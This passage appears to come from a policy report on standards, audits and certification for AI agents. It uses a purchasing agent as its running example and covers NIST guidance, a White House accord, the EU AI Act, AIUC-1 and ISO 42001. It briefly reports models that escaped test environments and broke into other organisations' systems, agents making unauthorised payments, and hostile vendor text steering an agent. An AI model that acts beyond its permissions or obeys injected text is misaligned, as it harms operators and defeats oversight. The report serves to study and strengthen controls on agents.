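The sampled tests are harder to automate, because someone has to keep producing realistic invoices that the model has not seen before. A supplier that changes its model every month and wants to show each time that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent would need about 36,000 such invoices a year, even if the agent never missed one.

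## The agent standards now being written and who can enforce them

A supplier will run tests on 36,000 new invoices a year only if it loses something by skipping them. The American government has so far asked AI companies to control their agents voluntarily. The European Union has binding rules, but the strictest ones cover only some uses of agents, and the technical standards that support them are late. Suppliers can already buy a certificate for an agent from a start-up that also sells insurance for agents.

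### American guidance under a new name

American government documents now call AI "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but in the new guidance an "SI agent" is a system that acts on its own towards a goal someone has given it, which would include the purchasing agent.

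NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, gives the agency's main project on agents three aims: to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to research agent security and identity. NIST invited comments on security until March 9 and on identity until April 2. The announcement contains no requirement that a supplier could be tested against.

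Work on identity has continued with a series of articles on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in the series, was published in October. Identity matters for runtime controls because many rules depend on who is acting. If the purchasing agent logs in to a vendor's website with the purchasing manager's password, the vendor cannot tell which of them placed an order, and the company cannot cut off the agent without also locking out the manager.

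NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more specific. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Its advice on runtime controls includes the following:

- give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task needs;
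- restrict its network access, with an approved list where possible, and route the access it does need through a monitored gateway;
- write a control policy that software can enforce automatically;
- build a way to block, contain or terminate the agent's activity quickly.

The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and tell them to test their controls by attacking them before relying on them. An assessor could test an approved list exactly, but deciding which tools a task needs takes judgement, and the practices set no pass mark for that decision. The agencies also recommend that companies work with external auditors, but nobody checks whether they do.

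The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions, such as making unauthorised payments, that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules. They count an action as instructed if an attacker caused it. A forbidden order would therefore be a control incident if the purchasing agent placed it on its own initiative, but not if hostile text on a vendor's page led the agent to place it. The distinction helps researchers who study how agents misbehave, but the company loses the same money either way, so a standard for purchasing agents would have to cover both cases.

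These practices closely resemble NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and cite it throughout. They could gain force in the same indirect way, through negligence cases.

### The White House accord

On the day of the renaming, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page safety accord. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

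1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The wording about break-ins followed several real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases.

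The third layer comes closest to certification, but the companies have not yet agreed on what the auditor should test. They promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they set those standards, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same stop mechanism.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord resembles the assurances that the Pentagon accepted from contractors before CMMC, except that those contractors had signed contracts. It covers the companies that make the models, so it would not apply to a small firm that builds a purchasing agent on one.

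The federal tests of new models are voluntary too. Under the order Trump signed on June 2, the government asks developers for access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). By August the White House had finished a framework for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). A group of policy advocates then asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The tests are of little use to customers, who cannot read them, and they measure how dangerous a model could be rather than whether the controls around an agent work.

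### What the EU AI Act requires of agents

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its strictest duties apply to systems with "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure. The supplier of a high-risk system must build it to record events automatically and to let a person oversee and stop it. The supplier must also manage the system's risks and make it suitably accurate and secure.

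The purchasing agent probably falls outside this group. If its supplier adapted it to rank job applicants, the log and the stop mechanism would become legal requirements. The duties for ordinary agents are much lighter. For example, people who deal directly with an AI system should generally know that they are doing so, which would matter when the agent emails a vendor's sales staff. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, and the makers of the most capable ones must test them and report serious incidents.

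Under the EU AI Act, the supplier assesses its own system for most high-risk uses and declares that it complies, much as contractors do in the first phase of the US Defense Department's CMMC program. National authorities can inspect the system afterwards, order it off the market, and fine the supplier up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The supplier still needs to know what "suitably secure" means in practice. European standards bodies are supposed to provide the details, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard gets the presumption of conformity. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, began that October. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing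 them because the standards were not ready. For uses such as hiring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. The EU passed the legal duty before the detailed standards were ready, whereas with the Orange Book the American government had detailed criteria years before it required anyone to meet them.

### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1 is a private standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It covers a specific agent, including its tools and permissions, and contains more than 50 controls.

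*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the standard's first accredited auditor. The supplier first decides which agent to certify. AIUC looks for gaps in the agent's controls and helps the supplier close them. It then tests the agent in conditions meant to resemble real attacks, and the outside auditor examines the evidence. Finally, AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Most organisations take about four to eight weeks, compared with one to two years for an EAL4 evaluation under the Common Criteria.

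AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists the controls that would apply if an agent tried to make an unauthorised refund. These controls also fit the purchasing agent well.

| Purchasing agent's control | Closest control in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted vendors | Authorisation and validation of each use of a tool |
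| Spending limit of $20,000 a month | Limits on the rate or value of transactions |
| Log | Records of each use of a tool |
| Human approval above $1,000 | Human approval of sensitive actions, as an optional extra |

A separate test checks whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data or make decisions outside its intended scope. This comes much closer to testing a spending limit than anything in an ordinary SOC 2 audit does. But human approval is optional, so a buyer could not assume that a certified purchasing agent has an approval rule.

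Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, writes that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts and that the auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. KPMG (2026) put one of its own agents through more than 900 tests, including tests for false statements, harmful content and attempts to manipulate the agent. Its announcement does not report how many tests the agent failed. If 900 independent tests were split equally among six kinds of failure, passing all 150 tests for one kind would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 2 per cent for that kind.

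AIUC itself cautioned the Financial Stability Board that certifying a provider does not show whether a bank has configured and controlled a particular agent properly. For example, the purchasing agent's supplier may be certified even if a customer accidentally sets the spending limit at $200,000.

AIUC also recommended that banks record what an agent did, its permissions and any human approvals, instead of relying on the agent's written account of its reasoning. That account may not match how the agent reached its decision. An assessor can check a logged order against the vendor's copy, but has no comparable way to check a stated reason.

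### Who checks the checker

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser considers these incentives the most important question about the scheme. He compares them to those before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid credit rating agencies for ratings that misled investors. The supplier also chooses its auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "agent", decides what counts as the agent.

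AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded, is a precedent in their favour.

The more of the loss AIUC would bear, the more reason the insurance gives it to test strictly. Suppose passing a weak agent adds $100,000 to the expected losses from that agent. If AIUC insures one certified agent in ten and carries a quarter of the risk on each, passing the weak agent costs it $2,500 on average, which is probably less than it would lose by turning a customer away. If it insured every certified agent and carried all the risk, the cost would be $100,000. To judge whether the insurance makes the tests stricter, a buyer would need to know what share of certified agents AIUC insures and how much of the risk it carries on each.

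AIUC helps fix the agent and then tests it, which raises another concern. ISO rules bar accredited bodies that certify management systems from consulting for the same clients, because they would end up judging their own advice. The outside auditor offers some protection, but it audits after AIUC has done the technical testing and depends on AIUC for its accreditation.

AIUC does check its auditors before fully accrediting them. Sensiba started with provisional accreditation, while AIUC-1's process required a "witness audit", in which someone observes the auditor at work. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on November 4. Sensiba names five other firms in the program: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers audits of operational controls as well. (This BSI is the British standards organisation, not the German cybersecurity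 agency.)

The number of certified agents still appears to be small. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the certified companies, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026) shows another, listed since April. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which makes financial software, was certified in November. Including KPMG itself, at least seven companies are certified. Some of them have other interests in the scheme. KPMG, for example, is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standard, and its announcement mentions a possible "broader assurance relationship" with AIUC.

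### The accountants' joint offering

AIUC-1 gained a much more established partner in October 2026, when the AICPA, which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, and AIUC launched a joint certification. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

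The partnership could do more to get AIUC-1 enforced than any change to its tests. Large customers already ask software companies for SOC 2 reports, so they could add the agent tests to the same request without learning a new scheme. OWASP's Top Ten spread in a similar way when card networks and customers cited it. But as with SOC 2, busy customers may not read the report.

The AICPA is revising SOC 2 at the same time. It is accepting comments until mid-January on changes to the criteria that auditors use, according to its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. If the AICPA added controls for agents to those criteria, any accounting firm qualified to do SOC 2 work could examine those controls, even without AIUC's accreditation.

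### ISO 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI. The supplier of the purchasing agent could earn either certificate without anyone sending the agent a trial order.

ISO 42001 separates roles more clearly than AIUC-1 does. ISO writes the standard, certification bodies assess companies against it, and national accreditors check the certification bodies. The certification bodies now have their own international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI describes as a way to ensure auditors have consistent skills and are thorough enough.

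There are still few assessors. The American accreditor granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved four bodies by September 2026.

Zeltser and Sigman both reasonably treat the two certificates as complementary, because a well-run company can still build a faulty agent, and an agent that works well at first can deteriorate if the company never reviews it. But a customer cannot rely on an ISO 42001 certificate to establish that a $20,000 limit works. The certificate also does not give a supplier the presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act, for which European bodies are writing separate standards.

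### Open lists and protocols

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists broad classes of risk, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and abused permissions. Like the original Top Ten, it helps people decide what to look for but doesn't give assessors a fixed test. It already has some indirect influence because AIUC-1 maps its own controls to the list.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting agents to tools. Anthropic released it in 2024 and later handed it to a foundation. Its specification states that the software running an agent should get the user's consent before using a tool, but also that the protocol cannot enforce this. The project has conformance tests, but they check only whether software exchanges messages as the protocol requires. Software could pass them even if its agent orders the wrong product.

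The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has received several drafts on agent identity. Some would let a vendor see both the agent and the employee it acts for by extending OAuth, a system that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. The IETF does not certify products, so other organisations would have to require products to follow a finished standard.

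The Cloud Security Alliance goes further with AARM, which has a conformance process for runtime controls but no separate certification body.

| Effort | Who checks | Who can refuse or exclude a supplier | Closest earlier regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's October practices | Nobody | Nobody, though a court may consider them | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |
| White House accord | Internal teams and an external auditor | Nobody | Defence contractors' assurances before CMMC |
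| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mostly the supplier, then national authorities | National authorities | The first phase of CMMC |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an auditor it accredits | AIUC can refuse a certificate; customers can buy elsewhere | SOC 2, with some of Underwriters Laboratories |
| ISO 42001 | An accredited certification body | The body can refuse a certificate; customers can buy elsewhere | ISO 27001 |
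| OWASP's list for agents | Nobody | Organisations that cite it in contracts | The OWASP Top Ten |
| AARM | Its working group | The group can reject a claim; customers can buy elsewhere | OWASP's ASVS, with reviewers added |
| MCP and IETF drafts | Automated tests for MCP; nobody for the drafts | Platforms that choose to require them | Web certificate rules, without the browser makers |

Only the national authorities in this table can bar a supplier from a whole market, and only for the uses the law covers.

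### Companies that could become gatekeepers

Several private companies could probably exclude an unsafe agent, but none yet has all three advantages that browser makers had over certificate authorities: a decisive sanction, public evidence and little to lose by acting.

The model suppliers are the most obvious candidates to enforce a standard, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the market. Any of them could require its customers to put a policy enforcement point around every agent that spends money. But a supplier that cut off a customer would lose fees, and the customer could move to a rival model unless all three companies applied the same rule. A supplier also sees the requests sent to its model but not necessarily what the enforcement point does with them. It may also sell its own agents, which would make its decisions about competitors look suspicious.

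Card networks already have the contracts and can refuse payments. They would be effective against an agent that pays by card, but many businesses pay vendors by bank transfer. As with merchants, a network would lose the fee on every transaction it blocked.

A large online marketplace is in a stronger position. It can block an agent from its website the same day, and it keeps the customer if the purchasing manager goes back to ordering by hand. Its weakness as a judge is that it may want to block agents for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, an agent that compares prices across ten websites ignores the advertising and recommendations that earn the marketplace money.

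### A certificate that limits the gatekeeper

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this conflict for a user who already has an account on a platform and wants an agent to operate it. The paper compares three arrangements: the platform decides whether the agent gets access, the user decides, or the agent gets protected access if it holds a certificate.

They assume that the parties invest first and bargain over the gains later. The bargaining gives each party its Shapley value, the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join one at a time. An example with invented numbers shows why control over access matters. Suppose the company, the supplier of its purchasing agent and a marketplace can together create $90,000 of value, but the supplier must first spend $32,000 to make the agent work on the marketplace.

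If the marketplace can block the agent, no value is created unless all three parties join. Each party adds the full $90,000 when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so each gets $30,000. The supplier would lose $2,000 by investing, so it does not invest.

If the company has a right to use the agent, it and the supplier can create, say, $60,000 without the marketplace's cooperation. The marketplace then adds only the remaining $30,000, and only when it joins last, so its share falls to $10,000. The company and the supplier get $40,000 each, which leaves the supplier with $8,000 after its investment.

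The second arrangement has a safety problem. Suppose a $5,000 control would prevent $20,000 of harm to other marketplace users. The supplier bears none of that harm, so it has no financial reason to buy the control. Under the third arrangement, the supplier needs the control to get a certificate, and the marketplace may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. The supplier still makes $3,000, so it invests and the harm does not occur.

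In Zhang and Xu's model, certification screens out unsafe agents and also takes away part of the platform's power to refuse access. The requirements include the user's clear authorisation, the ability to revoke it, auditable records, and limits on how often the agent uses the site. Zhang and Xu do not claim that this arrangement is always best, because they think the platform should have more control where automated access threatens other people's privacy or the security of the system. They also describe their simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute.

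The earlier regimes suggest a weakness in this plan. Google could drop Entrust after years of broken promises without waiting for an auditor, but a marketplace under Zhang and Xu's rule would have to keep admitting an agent for as long as its certificate lasted. NIAP left Ivanti's product on its list for well over a year after serious flaws became public. If a certification body were that slow to act on a dangerous agent, the one company able to block the agent would have to keep admitting it. The plan would work better if a platform could suspend a certified agent immediately on specific evidence and someone else quickly reviewed the suspension.

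### Cheap tests, frequent releases and shared models

The history of certification may be least useful for predicting the cost of testing. Human labour limited almost every earlier scheme, from the Orange Book to FIPS 140, but software can send an agent thousands of trial orders overnight. At 20 cents each, 3,000 trials would cost $600, compared with the $50,000 laboratory fee in the earlier example, so a scheme could afford to repeat them often.

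AIUC-1 requires technical tests every quarter and an audit every year. But a supplier that changes its model every month will have three versions in a quarter, and the quarterly test may examine only one. AIUC itself advised the Financial Stability Board that an important change, such as a new model, should lead to a reassessment of whatever it affects. Zeltser points out that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, and tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

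Cheap testing has limits. A supplier can adjust its agent until it passes a familiar set of tests, which is why the PCI council kept changing its test websites. Testing also still requires skilled people to write realistic new cases and judge whether an unusual order was a mistake.

Because many agents rely on models from a few suppliers, an evaluator that finds a fault in one widely used model can warn the suppliers of thousands of agents at once, much as the researchers who traced ROCA could follow a single library through many smartcards. The same fault could also invalidate the test results for all those agents on the same day. AIUC warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can itself become "a source of correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC's own scheme, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate.

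### Voluntary or binding standards

The best argument for keeping standards voluntary for now is that nobody yet knows which tests predict harm. If a law required testing with 900 adversarial prompts, suppliers would work to pass those 900 prompts. AIUC can revise its standard every quarter, while the EU has struggled to produce its first technical standards by its own deadlines. NIST's early programming standards show the risk of writing detailed rules for technology that is about to change. A mandatory scheme would also need many more assessors than now exist, and 92 authorised firms were too few for CMMC.

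Voluntary schemes attract suppliers that expect to pass, and the rest can stay out. The six companies behind the White House accord can stop following it without paying a fine. A supplier that wants better controls may still hesitate if they make its agent slower or more expensive than a competitor's. British telecom companies asked for legal rules for the same reason. Some people an agent can harm, such as other users of a marketplace, have no contract with its supplier and cannot ask for a certificate.

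Both arguments are stronger for some controls than for others. A legislature could already require an agent that spends a company's money to have a spending limit enforced outside the model, a log that the agent cannot change and a working stop mechanism. Assessors know how to test these controls, and the requirement would still apply if the supplier changed models. The case for waiting is stronger for rules about the agent's judgement, such as how often it may accept a fraudulent invoice, because whether an agent met a fixed threshold would depend heavily on who wrote the invoices. Someone would still have to enforce a binding rule of the first kind, and no US agency has yet taken on that job for purchasing agents.
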